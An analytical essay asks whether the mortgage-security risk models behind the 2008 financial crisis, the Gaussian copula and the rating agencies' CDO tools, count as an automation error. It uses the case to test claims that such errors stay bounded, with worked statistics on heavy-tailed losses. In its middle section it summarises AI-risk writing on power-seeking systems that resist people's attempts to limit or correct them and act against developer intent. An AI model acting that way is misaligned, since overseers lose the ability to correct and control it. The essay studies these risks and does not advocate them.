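# Whether the risk models behind the 2008 financial crisis count as automation error

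## The crisis, the securities and the argument

The financial crisis of 2008 was the most severe since the Great Depression. It began with home loans in the United States, spread to the banks and funds that held securities built on those loans, and led to a long recession that affected most of the world economy. Banks, rating agencies and regulators had relied on mathematical models that greatly underestimated the risk of these securities.

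The 2008 crisis bears on a debate about artificial intelligence. An automation error is harm caused by an automated system's wrong output or action, when nobody intends harm and the system pursues no goal of its own. Some writers on AI risk make the boundedness claim, which is that damage from automation errors stays below some limit. The crisis looks like a counterexample, because the risk models were badly wrong and the losses ran to trillions of dollars. Whether it is one depends a good deal on what people used the models for.

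### From home loans to securities

A lender that makes a home loan can keep it and collect payments for decades, or sell it and lend the money again. During the housing boom, US lenders sold many of their loans. The buyer, often an investment bank, pooled a thousand or more loans and issued bonds, called mortgage-backed securities, that paid investors from the borrowers' repayments. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support mortgage lending, had long dominated this business. Private firms doubled their issuance between 2003 and 2005 and accounted for over half of the total in 2005 and 2006, according to *Origins of the Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits. Many of the loans in the private pools were subprime, meaning that the borrowers had weak credit records.

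An investor who wants safety has no obvious reason to buy a share in a pool of subprime loans. Bankers therefore divided the pool into tranches, slices that bear losses in a fixed order. *The Credit Crunch of 2007* (Hull, 2008) gives a simplified example. For a pool worth $100 million, the senior slice would be $75 million, the middle slice $20 million and the first-loss slice $5 million. Bankers call the arrangement a waterfall because the borrowers' payments flow down from the top slice. Senior investors receive their promised 6% before middle investors receive 10%, and first-loss investors are promised 30% to compensate for being paid last.

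Losses fall on the slices in the opposite order. If defaults cost the pool $3 million, the first-loss investors bear the whole loss. At $15 million, the first-loss slice is gone and the middle investors have lost $10 million, half of what they put in. The senior investors lose money only when losses pass $25 million. So the senior slice is much safer than the loans behind it, and the rating agencies gave it AAA, their top grade.

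AAA bonds sold easily. Hedge funds bought the first-loss slices, or the lenders kept them. The middle slices were harder to sell because they carried real risk and a mediocre rating, typically BBB, the lowest that still counts as "investment grade". "So we created the investor," a Credit Suisse banker says of the industry's response in *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

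The new investor was another pool, which bankers built by buying middle tranches from many mortgage-backed securities. They then divided this pool into senior, middle and first-loss tranches again. Tranches cut from a pool of bonds or loans are called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. If the pool consists of asset-backed securities, here mostly tranches of mortgage-backed securities, the product is an ABS CDO. The argument for these products was diversification. If a tranche backed by loans in one region went bad, tranches backed by loans elsewhere would probably keep paying, and the lower tranches of the CDO could absorb the losses. The rating agencies accepted this argument. About 80% of the tranches of these CDOs received high ratings, according to the FDIC, although the securities in their pools had not. Some bankers also pooled tranches of CDOs into a "CDO squared".

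The second round of slicing changes how losses are distributed. Suppose, using Hull's proportions, that every mortgage pool loses 20%. In each pool, the first-loss slice absorbs 5 percentage points and the middle slice, which makes up 20% of the pool, absorbs the other 15, so it loses 75% of its value. A CDO made up of those middle slices therefore also loses 75%. Its first-loss and middle tranches absorb the first 25 points, and its senior tranche, which makes up 75% of the CDO, absorbs the other 50. The senior tranche's holders lose two thirds of their money, while the senior holders of the original mortgage-backed securities lose nothing.

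| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the middle slices | Loss on the senior slices | Loss on the senior tranche of the ABS CDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | none | none |
| 15% | 50% | none | 33.3% |
| 20% | 75% | none | 66.7% |
| 25% | 100% | none | 100% |

All of this assumes that the pools fail together. If only one pool in ten fails, the senior tranche of the CDO is safe. The tranche's risk therefore depends on default correlation, which is how strongly borrowers or bonds tend to default together. Estimates of this correlation are uncertain, and Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) showed that modest errors in a model's inputs can mean that a AAA tranche has a real chance of default.

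Actual deals had more and thinner slices than the example. Hull (2010) reports in *Credit Ratings and the Securitization of Subprime Mortgages* that the AAA slices typically took up 75% to 85% of a subprime pool and all the BBB slices together 3% or less, with a single BBB slice often only about 1% wide. The common type of ABS CDO held about a hundred of these BBB slices. In one 2006 deal that Hull describes, the three BBB slices would lose everything once losses on the pool passed 2.4%, 3.25% and 4.35% respectively. After all the slicing, bankers had often made close to $90 of AAA securities from each $100 of subprime loans.

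### What a AAA rating allowed

Three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, dominated the rating business, and the issuer of a bond paid them to rate it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010) gives Moody's own benchmarks, under which a $1 million bond with the top grade, AAA, had an expected loss of less than $16 over five years. For a bond at the upper end of the BBB range, the expected loss was up to $6,050.

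The grade also had legal force. Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is money the owners lose before depositors and other creditors do, and to hold more of it against riskier assets. In November 2001 US regulators cut the risk weight on privately issued tranches rated AAA or AA from 1 to 0.2 (Miller 2017, *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis*), so a BBB tranche then required five times as much capital as a AAA tranche of the same size. Ratings also limited what other investors could buy. Money market funds, where companies and households park cash, could buy only securities with the two highest short-term grades or unrated securities of comparable quality, and pension funds could buy asset-backed securities only if they were rated A or better.

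Investors also relied on ratings for convenience. A contract for one of these securities could run to several hundred pages, and Hull thinks it is safe to assume that most buyers of AAA tranches did not read it. Many pension funds and endowments used the rating in place of their own analysis because they had no staff who could check the agencies' work and lacked the loan-by-loan data.

Investors could buy more protection through a credit default swap, a contract in which the seller promises to cover the losses if a bond defaults. The insurer AIG sold a great many of these on the safest-looking CDO tranches. Its contracts let the buyers demand collateral if ratings fell.

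### From summer 2007 to early 2009

US house prices peaked in mid-2006, and by the summer of 2007 rising defaults were affecting the securities. Two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and in July the agencies began to downgrade mortgage securities in bulk. The FDIC counts more than 8,000 downgrades of such products in 2007, eight times as many as in 2006, and almost 40,000 in the first nine months of 2008. Lenders stopped accepting mortgage securities as collateral for overnight and other short-term loans, and firms that depended on those loans had to sell assets into a falling market. On 12 March 2008 clients and trading partners began a run on Bear Stearns itself, and JPMorgan Chase took it over with a $30 billion loan from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The government put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship on 7 September. Lehman Brothers,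 another investment bank, declared bankruptcy on 15 September. A day later AIG ran out of cash to meet its collateral calls, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion in return for an 80% stake. Investors pulled a net $169 billion out of money market funds that week. Washington Mutual, with assets of $307 billion, then became the largest bank failure in US history. Congress rejected a $700 billion rescue program, then passed it on a second vote after heavy stock market losses, according to the encyclopedia entry at Econlib. In January 2009 the government was still assembling an aid package for Bank of America.

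### The two models and the popular verdict

Two models figure in most accounts of how so many institutions misjudged the risk. One is the Gaussian copula, a family of models that combines the default probabilities of many loans or bonds into a distribution of losses for the whole pool. Rating agencies and banks used it to judge how safe a CDO tranche was, and the results depended heavily on the default correlation they assumed.

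Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability, such as on 1% of days. Banks typically computed it from the past two or three years of market movements. Regulators let the big US investment banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed.

Salmon's (2009) *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, subtitled "The Formula that Killed Wall Street", made the copula notorious. In 2000, while working at JPMorgan Chase, the statistician David X. Li published a copula method for default correlation. Defaults are rare, so there is little historical data on them. According to Salmon, Li got around this by inferring correlation from the market prices of credit default swaps. Wall Street could now put one number on the risk of almost any bundle of debt, and the CDO market grew from $275 billion in 2000 to $4.7 trillion in 2006. But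 the swaps had existed for less than a decade, and house prices had soared throughout that time. When house prices fell across the whole country, correlations rose sharply and the AAA ratings failed. Salmon concluded that Li's formula would go down in history as "instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses" of the crisis.

*Wired* put the article on its cover, and Salmon later won the American Statistical Association's reporting award for 2010 (Salmon, 2012, introduction). Scholars have made more careful versions of the same point. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) named overreliance on statistical models that ignored economy-wide default correlation as one of the main causes of what they called the credit rating disaster. MacKenzie and Spears (2013) wrote a history of the copula, *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, based partly on 114 interviews with market participants. They thought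 Salmon's argument needed qualifying but agreed that the model was implicated.

Despite its subtitle, much of Salmon's article is about people. Salmon reports that academics warned the banks about the model, that the managers in charge did not understand the warnings, and that the banks were making too much money to stop. One former rating agency employee says in the article that Li can't be blamed, because Li only invented the model.

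### The argument and the main reply

Set beside the boundedness claim, the popular verdict turns into an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The models were automation. Programs did all or part of a task, judging the risk of a bond or a portfolio, that people used to do.
2. What went wrong was an honest error. The people who built and used the models believed the results.
3. That error caused damage in the trillions of dollars.
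4. So automation errors are not bounded.

Premises 1 and 2 bring the case under the boundedness claim, which covers only unintended harm from automated systems. Premise 3 gives the size of the harm. One case is enough to refute a claim that damage always stays below a limit, provided the limit is lower than the damage in 2008. A critic could dispute the conclusion in several ways. Perhaps analysts and traders made the real decisions and the software only did their arithmetic. Perhaps the bankers knew that the numbers were too good. Or perhaps the models were an honest mistake, but debt and panic caused most of the harm.

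The best-known reply is about incentives. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was the result of "human action and inaction, not of Mother Nature or ...". Lenders who sold their loans had little reason to care whether borrowers would repay. The firms that assembled CDOs earned fees on volume, the rating agencies depended on the issuers whose bonds they rated, and traders kept their annual bonuses even if the next year went badly. The Commission also faulted financial firms and rating agencies for letting mathematical models replace judgment in too many instances, but it blamed this on bad management and added that risk management too often "became risk justification".

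An Econlib entry distinguishes moral hazard, in which people can profit from a risk without bearing the loss, from cognitive failure, in which they act on faulty assumptions about what might happen. It finds both in every part of the system that the crisis touched. The argument from 2008 holds only if cognitive failure caused the damage. Critics of the argument reply that moral hazard caused it, and that the crisis therefore belongs in a different reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how large a new case is likely to be. They would group it with earlier credit booms and frauds, and would not use it to predict what happens when a program gives a wrong answer and nobody stands to gain from believing it.

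## What it means to say that automated errors stay bounded

Writers who make the boundedness claim rarely give a figure for the limit. Someone who writes that automation errors do limited damage could mean at least four things:

1. Hard cap: no single error can cost more than a stated amount.
2. Record: no error so far has cost more than a stated amount.
3. Correction: people notice errors and stop them before the damage gets out of hand.
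4. Survival: errors do not wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

Suppose for now that the 2008 crisis was an automation error and that it cost $2 trillion, a round figure at the low end of "trillions". It would then refute any hard cap below $2 trillion and break any lower record. To judge whether correction works, we also need to know when people noticed the error and what they could still do about it. The rating agencies began their mass downgrades in July 2007, fourteen months before Lehman Brothers failed. People had noticed that the ratings were wrong well before the worst of the crisis but did not prevent it, which counts against the view that spotting an error is most of the work of correcting it.

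If the claim that automated errors stay bounded means only that humanity will survive them, the 2008 crisis cannot refute it, however harshly one judges the risk models. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counts even major global recessions among the "endurable" risks.

### Damage that does not fight back

The usual argument for a limit is that a broken machine does not resist repair. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown with the loss of control over an AI system that seeks power. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but such damage "remains passive" and does not try to spread. Carlsmith writes that an AI system that does not seek power may still cause a lot of harm, but that harm is more easily limited by the power it already has, and the system will not try to keep its power when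 people step in. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain such a problem before it reached "an existential scale".

This claim is about correction, and its last few words set a very high limit. Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith counts power-seeking as high-impact if it causes more than $1 trillion of damage in total. A $2 trillion automation error would exceed that threshold but still be far smaller than the scale at which Carlsmith expects people to have intervened. The 2008 crisis therefore doesn't refute the argument, but the argument doesn't rule out another loss of that size.

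Later writers repeat the contrast. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an adversarial relationship with people is unique to AI, since other technologies do not actively resist attempts to limit their effects. The claim that automated errors stay bounded does not cover systems that pursue goals of their own, and an article published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, shows why that exclusion matters. It explains Bostrom's idea of a "malignant" failure, in which programmers make a minor error in specifying the goals of an AI system far more capable than anything else in the world. The programmers mean no harm, but the system has enough power for the result to be catastrophic.

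*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) comes closer to describing a hard cap when it says that the harm from current AI "is limited to power that we put directly in their control". This cap depends on how much power people hand over. A faulty thermostat can leave a house cold, while a faulty program that dispatches a region's power stations can black out the region. The 2008 case does not clearly refute this version either. Regulators and investors relied so heavily on credit ratings that they had arguably put a large part of the credit market under the control of the models behind those ratings. On that view, the harm stayed within a cap of trillions of dollars.

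The same paper also gives a reason to doubt that errors will be corrected. Williams and Yampolskiy draw on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. According to Perrow, accidents are inevitable in any system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly affects the others. Operators cannot make sense of what is happening while it happens, so they may notice that something is wrong and still not know what to switch off. Researchers who study organizations with very good safety records reply that careful training and a strong safety culture can prevent accidents for long periods. Williams and Yampolskiy describe one attempt to reconcile the two camps, according to which an accident will happen eventually but may not happen within the time anyone plans to run the system.

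Some sceptics of AI catastrophe argue that an AI system is just a faulty tool if it would not want to overpower humanity and could not do so. Such a tool could hurt people by accident or through misuse, but they claim only that the damage would not end humanity. They put most of their effort into showing that AI systems will not want a takeover or could not manage one, and they say much less about how large an accident could be.

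### Google DeepMind on mistakes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, discusses severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches highly skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It separates mistakes from misuse, where a user sets out to cause harm, and from misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In a mistake, a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the developer did not intend and the system did not know it would cause. The paper's example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a transmission line that it does not know needs maintenance.

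They conclude that severe harm from mistakes is "significantly less likely" than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper. This compares likelihoods and sets no cap on how much harm a mistake could cause. They define severe harm as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and give no dollar figure. A single disaster could not refute the comparison, since unlikely things happen, but it could be evidence against it.

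The main reason Shah and colleagues give is that no adversary is searching for gaps in the defences, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can reduce the risk drastically. Where people already have to defend against attackers, those defences should also stop errors. In industries that worry mainly about accidents, existing precautions generally suffice. Shah and colleagues add that a small number of actions could rarely cause severe harm without an adversary, and that society could simply ban AI systems from settings where this is possible. Engineers could also use a "shield", a separate system that checks each action before it takes effect, and deploy AI systems in stages, raising the stakes as they fix problems.

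Shah and colleagues make the reassurance conditional on people continuing to apply these practices to AI, and the potential harm from mistakes grows as AI systems do more in the world on their own. They name two settings where severe harm from a mistake is most plausible. An AI system doing scientific research could invent something dangerous without realizing the danger, and competition could push people to deploy AI in military applications despite extreme stakes. They do not list finance, although high stakes and competitive pressure also describe the CDO business of 2006 fairly well.

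The 2008 models probably don't count as mistakes in this sense. Shah and colleagues require the sequence of outputs to be short enough that the social and technical surroundings stay roughly constant, but the copula was in use for years while the CDO market grew enormously. They would more likely call this a structural risk, a category for harms that, as an article in Lawfare explains, fit neither misuse nor accident. The requirement about knowledge may also exclude the models. The paper uses "know" so broadly that a loan-approval program with a statistical bias counts as misaligned, because the fault is in the program or its training. A rating model with a bad correlation estimate might likewise count as misaligned. Their conclusion therefore covers a narrower set of cases than "automation error" does, and citing it as evidence that honest errors in general stay small overstates it.

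In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) are much less confident in testing. They argue that even the most rigorous testing cannot anticipate every way a system might misread its instructions. AI will also be far more widespread than space shuttles or nuclear power plants, so even the rarest malfunctions are bound to occur somewhere. And because AI is so good at some tasks, even expert users may come to trust it without checking.

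Their evidence consists largely of invented scenarios, most of them based on smaller real incidents. In one, an engineer accidentally feeds simulated data into a public feed, and a utility's software shuts down several large power plants within seconds. In another, an automated missile defence system mistakes a glare on the horizon for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders see the interceptors, believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike. The software has no goal of its own and nobody intended harm, but the damage could be enormous because of how people respond to the error. The scenario shows that a very large automation error is conceivable. It doesn't show how likely one is, and Shah and colleagues may well be right about the likelihood.

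### Why a record without a disaster proves little

Part of the case for optimism rests on experience. Shah and colleagues write that safety practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they grant that this is partly because severe harm is a high bar. The record for AI is shorter, and how reassuring any record is depends on how the losses are distributed.

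Suppose every incident costs at least $10 million, and the chance of a loss above x is $10 million divided by x. Half of all losses then exceed $20 million, one in ten exceeds $100 million, one in 1,000 exceeds $10 billion and one in 100,000 exceeds $1 trillion. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because the chance of exceeding a given value falls slowly as that value grows.

In a record of 50 incidents, each has a 99.9% chance of staying at or below $10 billion, so the chance that all of them do is 0.999^50, or 95%. The largest loss in a typical record of this length is about $730 million, but an analyst who took that as the cap would be badly wrong. The next incident has a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding the largest loss so far, and if it does, it has an even chance of being at least twice as large and a 1 in 10 chance of being at least ten times as large. Even a record of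 1,000 incidents has a 99% chance of containing no trillion-dollar loss.

This distribution has no finite mean. Losses between $10 million and $100 million contribute about $23 million to the average. Losses between $100 million and $1 billion are ten times as large and ten times as rare, so they contribute another $23 million, as does each further tenfold step. Real losses have an upper limit. If they are capped at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the true average is about $171 million. But a typical record of 50 incidents has an average just under $60 million, about a third of the true figure, because the rare losses that make up much of the true average have not happened yet.

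In a thin-tailed distribution with the same minimum and median, the chance of exceeding a given loss halves with every further $10 million. Only one loss in 1,000 exceeds $110 million, and the largest of 50 is typically about $70 million. A record of 50 incidents would usually be enough to tell the two distributions apart. The spread of the moderate losses is a better guide to the danger than the size of the largest loss. But an analyst who extends the curve from losses of a few hundred million dollars to a few trillion is assuming that its shape does not change over that range.

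The problem does not depend on assuming a particular curve. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, each with the same chance p, the rule of three gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. This is because the probability of seeing no case is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. After 50 incidents without a trillion-dollar loss, the chance of such a loss in any one incident could still be as high as about 6%. In the heavy-tailed example the true chance is 1 in 100,000, and it would take about 300,000 incidents without such a loss to bring the upper limit down that far.

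Data on real AI incidents support a similar conclusion. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database and found some degree of malicious intent in 8. None of the other 84 cost anything like a trillion dollars, which puts the upper limit on the chance of such a loss at about 3.6% per incident. That figure assumes that the next incident will be like the earlier ones. Arnold and Toner note that the early accidents happened when people mostly used AI for low-stakes work, such as ranking newsfeeds and targeting advertisements.

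A good record can also make the next accident worse. Williams and Yampolskiy describe research on how disasters build up inside organizations as a run of safe years makes people complacent and they gradually accept departures from procedure.

### What one very large loss does to the estimate

Suppose 50 recorded incidents cost a total of $3 billion, which is close to typical for the heavy-tailed example, and one more costs $2 trillion.

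| Estimate | 50 incidents | The same 50 plus one loss of $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | about $730 million | $2 trillion |
| Average loss | $60 million | about $39 billion |
| Share of incidents above $1 trillion | none (upper limit about 6%) | about 2% (upper limit about 9%) |
| Chance of a loss above $1 trillion, from a curve fitted to all the losses | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 12,600 |

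The one added loss raises the average more than 650-fold and accounts for over 99.8% of all the money lost. The fitted curve changes much less, because it takes in all 51 losses, and on a logarithmic scale the new one is only a distant point among many. The estimated chance of another trillion-dollar loss rises about eightfold, which is still a large change to base on one case.

In thin-tailed data, a disagreement over whether to include an extra case would hardly affect the estimate. If the 50 losses came from the thin-tailed distribution and someone added a one-in-1,000 loss of $110 million, the average would rise from about $24 million to $26 million.

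Adding only the crisis to the record exaggerates the danger, because people bring up 2008 for the size of its losses, and the small failures of financial models are still left out. Anyone who counts the copula should also count the pricing errors and bad risk figures that cost a bank a few million dollars and never made the news. Suppose that a full count came to 10,000 incidents, and that those other than the crisis averaged $60 million. The share of incidents above $1 trillion would then be 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 51, but the average loss would be $260 million, still more than four times what it would be without the crisis.

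### Which class the crisis belongs to

Deciding whether to count the crisis is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. To estimate the chance that a particular flight will crash, an analyst could use the crash rate for all aircraft, for that make of aircraft or for that airline over the past ten years. The flight belongs to all three classes, but their rates differ, and the rates don't show which one to use.

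Hájek's 2007 paper, *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem affect not only the view that probability is a frequency but also the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief. More data does not fully remove the problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper, argues that statistical tools can reduce it efficiently for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million drivers can therefore do fairly well, but whether the next serious automation error could cost trillions is a question about one rare event, with very few past events of that size to compare it with.

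How the 2008 crisis affects the record of losses depends on which class of events an analyst chooses. If the class is wrong outputs from AI systems, the crisis is excluded and the record contains no trillion-dollar loss. If the class is failures of quantitative models, the crisis is by far the largest and dominates any estimate of the average loss. The crisis can also be classed with other banking crises that followed credit booms, where it is one of several large cases, some of which predate computers. An analyst who chooses this last class will learn something about debt but very little about automation.

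Two careful people could agree on how much money was lost in the 2008 financial crisis and still give very different estimates of how bad an automation error can get, because they disagree about whether the crisis counts as one. Whether it counts depends on what the risk models computed, who relied on the results and whether those people believed them.

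## How the Gaussian copula rated mortgage securities, and where it went wrong

To rate a tranche, an agency has to estimate how likely the pool behind it is to lose more than a given amount. If 1,000 loans each have a 5% chance of default, 50 will default on average, but a tranche that is well protected from losses might lose money only if more than 200 do. The chance of that also depends on how correlated the defaults are. The Gaussian copula estimates this chance from two main inputs, the default probability p and the correlation ρ (rho).

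### The model with one common factor

Modellers start by giving each loan a hidden variable X, which stands roughly for the borrower's financial health at the end of the period. For loan i,

Xᵢ = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ

M is the same for every loan, and modellers often think of it as the state of the economy. Zᵢ is specific to loan i and covers events such as the borrower's illness or job loss. M and all the Zs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the squares of the two weights add up to 1, each X is also standard normal, and any two Xs have correlation ρ.

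A loan defaults if its X falls below the threshold Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 5%, the threshold is about −1.645, because a standard normal variable falls below that value 5% of the time. Each loan therefore defaults with probability p, and a higher ρ makes defaults cluster more.

Now suppose that M is known. All the luck that remains is independent from one loan to the next, so in a very large pool the share of loans that default is almost exactly

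Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · M) / √(1 − ρ)]

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, this share is 4.1% when M is 0 and 14.3% when M is −2. M is −2 or lower in about one draw in 44. With ρ = 0.3, the shares are 2.5% and 25.6%. A higher correlation lowers the share in ordinary times and raises it much more in bad times, while the average stays at 5%.

The default share rises as M falls, so the chance that it stays at or below some level x is just the chance that M stays above a certain value. Solving for that value gives a formula that the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek derived for large pools of similar loans:

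P(default share ≤ x) = Φ[(√(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)) / √ρ]

For a tranche that loses money once more than 20% of the pool defaults, Φ⁻¹(0.20) is −0.842. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, the expression in the square brackets is (0.949 × −0.842 + 1.645) / 0.316, or 2.68. Φ(2.68) is 99.6%, which leaves a 0.4% chance of loss.

| Default probability p | Correlation ρ | Chance that more than 20% of the pool defaults |
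|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 6.3% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 14.6% |

Tripling the correlation makes the loss more than eleven times as likely, and doubling the default probability makes it seventeen times as likely. In the Moody's statistics that Hull uses, 0.1% of AAA bonds and 1.8% of BBB bonds defaulted within five years. By that standard, the tranche falls between AAA and BBB in the top row and below BBB in every other row.

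### From Vasicek to CDO Evaluator

Vasicek did this work between 1987 and 1991, mostly for Diversified Corporate Loans. According to MacKenzie and Spears, the firm planned to let banks swap some of their loans for shares in a much larger pool of loans from many banks. Vasicek needed a model of how often companies default together to negotiate these swaps, though the banks weren't interested in them. In that model, X was the market value of a company's assets, and a company defaulted if that value was too low to cover its debts. There was almost no data on how these values move together. Vasicek used the multivariate normal distribution, the most familiar way to describe correlated variables.

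The formula works only if the loans are numerous and alike, with none large enough to dominate the pool. In 1997 JPMorgan released CreditMetrics, a program that avoided this restriction by simulating losses. The computer draws a set of correlated normal numbers, one for each borrower, checks which fall below their thresholds and adds up the losses. After a few hundred thousand rounds, the results show the whole distribution of losses. JPMorgan let other banks use the program because it wanted them to buy credit default swaps, and they first needed a way to measure how much risk the swaps would remove.

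Vasicek's formula and CreditMetrics cover a single period, so they show whether a company defaults but not when. David Li solved the problem of timing with the copula, a tool he took from actuarial science. Actuaries who priced annuities for married couples had usually treated the two deaths as independent, although the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. A group of researchers modelled this "broken heart" effect with a copula and found that accounting for it lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5%. A copula is a function C that joins two separate distributions into one. If F(x) is the chance that the wife dies by age x and G(y) the chance that the husband dies by age y, the chance of both is C[F(x), G(y)]. Li replaced the spouses with companies and the age at death with the time until default. The simplest choice for C was the one that corresponds to normal variables,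 which Vasicek and JPMorgan had already been using without calling it a copula.

Standard & Poor's released its own program of this kind, CDO Evaluator, in November 2001. It could run 100,000 scenarios on a desktop computer in about two and a half minutes. Fitch followed with Vector in July 2003 and Moody's with CDOROM in May 2004. Until then Moody's had relied mainly on a "diversity score", which turned assumed correlations into an equivalent number of independent bonds.

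Standard & Poor's CDO Evaluator was a one-period model like CreditMetrics, and the agency adopted Li's version only in December 2005. Fitch kept running a one-period model year by year, and Moody's seems to have stayed with one period as well. For this reason, MacKenzie and Spears call Salmon "quite wrong" to focus on Li in *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014). They write that the agencies' move to Li's version "was not central to the crisis". Investment banks did use Li's version heavily, but mostly for CDOs of corporate debt, where losses were large but not fatal.

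### How the agencies rated an ABS CDO

Each of the three agencies had one group that rated mortgage-backed securities and another that rated CDOs. When bankers began to make CDOs out of mortgage-backed securities, the CDO group took the mortgage group's ratings of those securities as given and ran nearly the same analysis it used for pools of corporate bonds.

That analysis needed a default probability for each security, a recovery rate (the share of the money that investors get back after a default) and a set of correlations. The CDO group could take the default probabilities from the ratings and estimate recovery rates from the few defaults on record. Correlations were harder to estimate. For two companies, an analyst could use the correlation between their share prices or look at how corporate defaults had clustered, but mortgage-backed securities have no share price, and hardly any had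 defaulted. Analysts also could not infer correlations from the prices of standard tranches, because no market in such tranches existed for mortgage-backed securities until February 2007.

In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2011) found from 87 interviews and the rating agencies' documents that the agencies relied a good deal on judgment. Standard & Poor's set the correlation at 0.3 for two securities from the same sector, such as subprime mortgages, and at 0.1 for securities from different sectors. It already used 0.3 for two companies in the same industry, partly because that figure gave ratings similar to those from an older rule of thumb that marked down bonds from any industry that made up too much of a pool. One publication suggests that Standard & Poor's estimated the figure for mortgage securities from data, but an interviewee told MacKenzie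 that the staff had tried and found the data too thin.

Moody's started from a correlation of 0.22 for subprime securities and added to it where it saw closer links, for example 0.1 if both securities dated from the same year. This brought the usual figure to about 0.3. Fitch seems to have used 0.55, but its model ran in yearly steps and treated a security that survived one year as starting afresh the next, so the higher figure may have been no stricter in practice. By 2006 and 2007 Fitch was rating only about 15% of CDOs anyway.

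In 2001 a correlation of 0.3 looked cautious. MacKenzie cites an estimate that losses on pairs of US mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 had an average correlation of just 0.06. Subprime securities also typically made up only 30% to 40% of an ABS CDO's pool at the time, and the rest came from sources such as credit cards, car loans and aircraft leases. If 35% of a pool is subprime, only about one pair of securities in eight consists of two subprime securities. By 2004 three quarters or more of the pool was commonly subprime, so more than half of all pairs consisted of two subprime securities. This made the 0.3 the most important number in the rating, even though its value had not changed.

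Vasicek's formula shows how much depended on it. Suppose a CDO holds many BBB tranches, each with a 1.8% chance of default over five years, and that a defaulted tranche is worth nothing. The CDO's top tranche deserves a AAA rating if its chance of loss is no more than 0.1%.

| Correlation between the BBB tranches | Chance that more than 40% of them default | Largest possible AAA tranche, as a share of the CDO |
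|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | under 1% |

One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB tranches unprofitable to build. The table makes this plausible, since bankers profited by turning BBB tranches into a product that was mostly AAA. At a correlation of 0.9, the pool behaves almost like a single BBB bond, so slicing it achieves very little.

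### Diversification counted twice

To ask what the correlation should have been, one has to go back to the loans. Hull and the finance professor Alan White did this with a model that has two kinds of common factor. The hidden variable for loan i in pool j is

√(αρ) · M + √((1 − α)ρ) · Mⱼ + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢⱼ

M affects every mortgage in the country, while Mⱼ affects only the mortgages in pool j. The new parameter α runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the default correlation that comes from the nationwide factor. Default rates in different pools are independent when α is 0, and all pools of the same quality have the same default rate when α is 1.

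In a pool of a thousand loans, the individual Zs largely cancel out, leaving √α · M + √(1 − α) · Mⱼ, which alone determines whether the pool's BBB tranche fails. The correlation of this quantity between any two pools is α. In this model, then, a correlation of 0.3 between two BBB tranches means that only 30% of the variation in pool performance is nationwide and the other 70% is specific to each pool.

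That may be sensible for two companies in the same industry, because a company can fail through its own bad management. A pool of a thousand mortgages has no comparable risk of its own. Hull argues that if the pools are already well spread across the United States, α should be close to 1, because combining them adds hardly any further diversification. MacKenzie compares the rating process to eating a free lunch twice, because the mortgage group had already given each pool credit for holding many loans in many places, and the CDO group then gave credit for diversification again based on the modest correlation between the pools.

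Hull also describes the extreme case in which the BBB tranches are extremely thin and α is 1. Either all of them survive intact or all of them lose everything, so every tranche of a CDO built from them carries the same risk and should be rated BBB.

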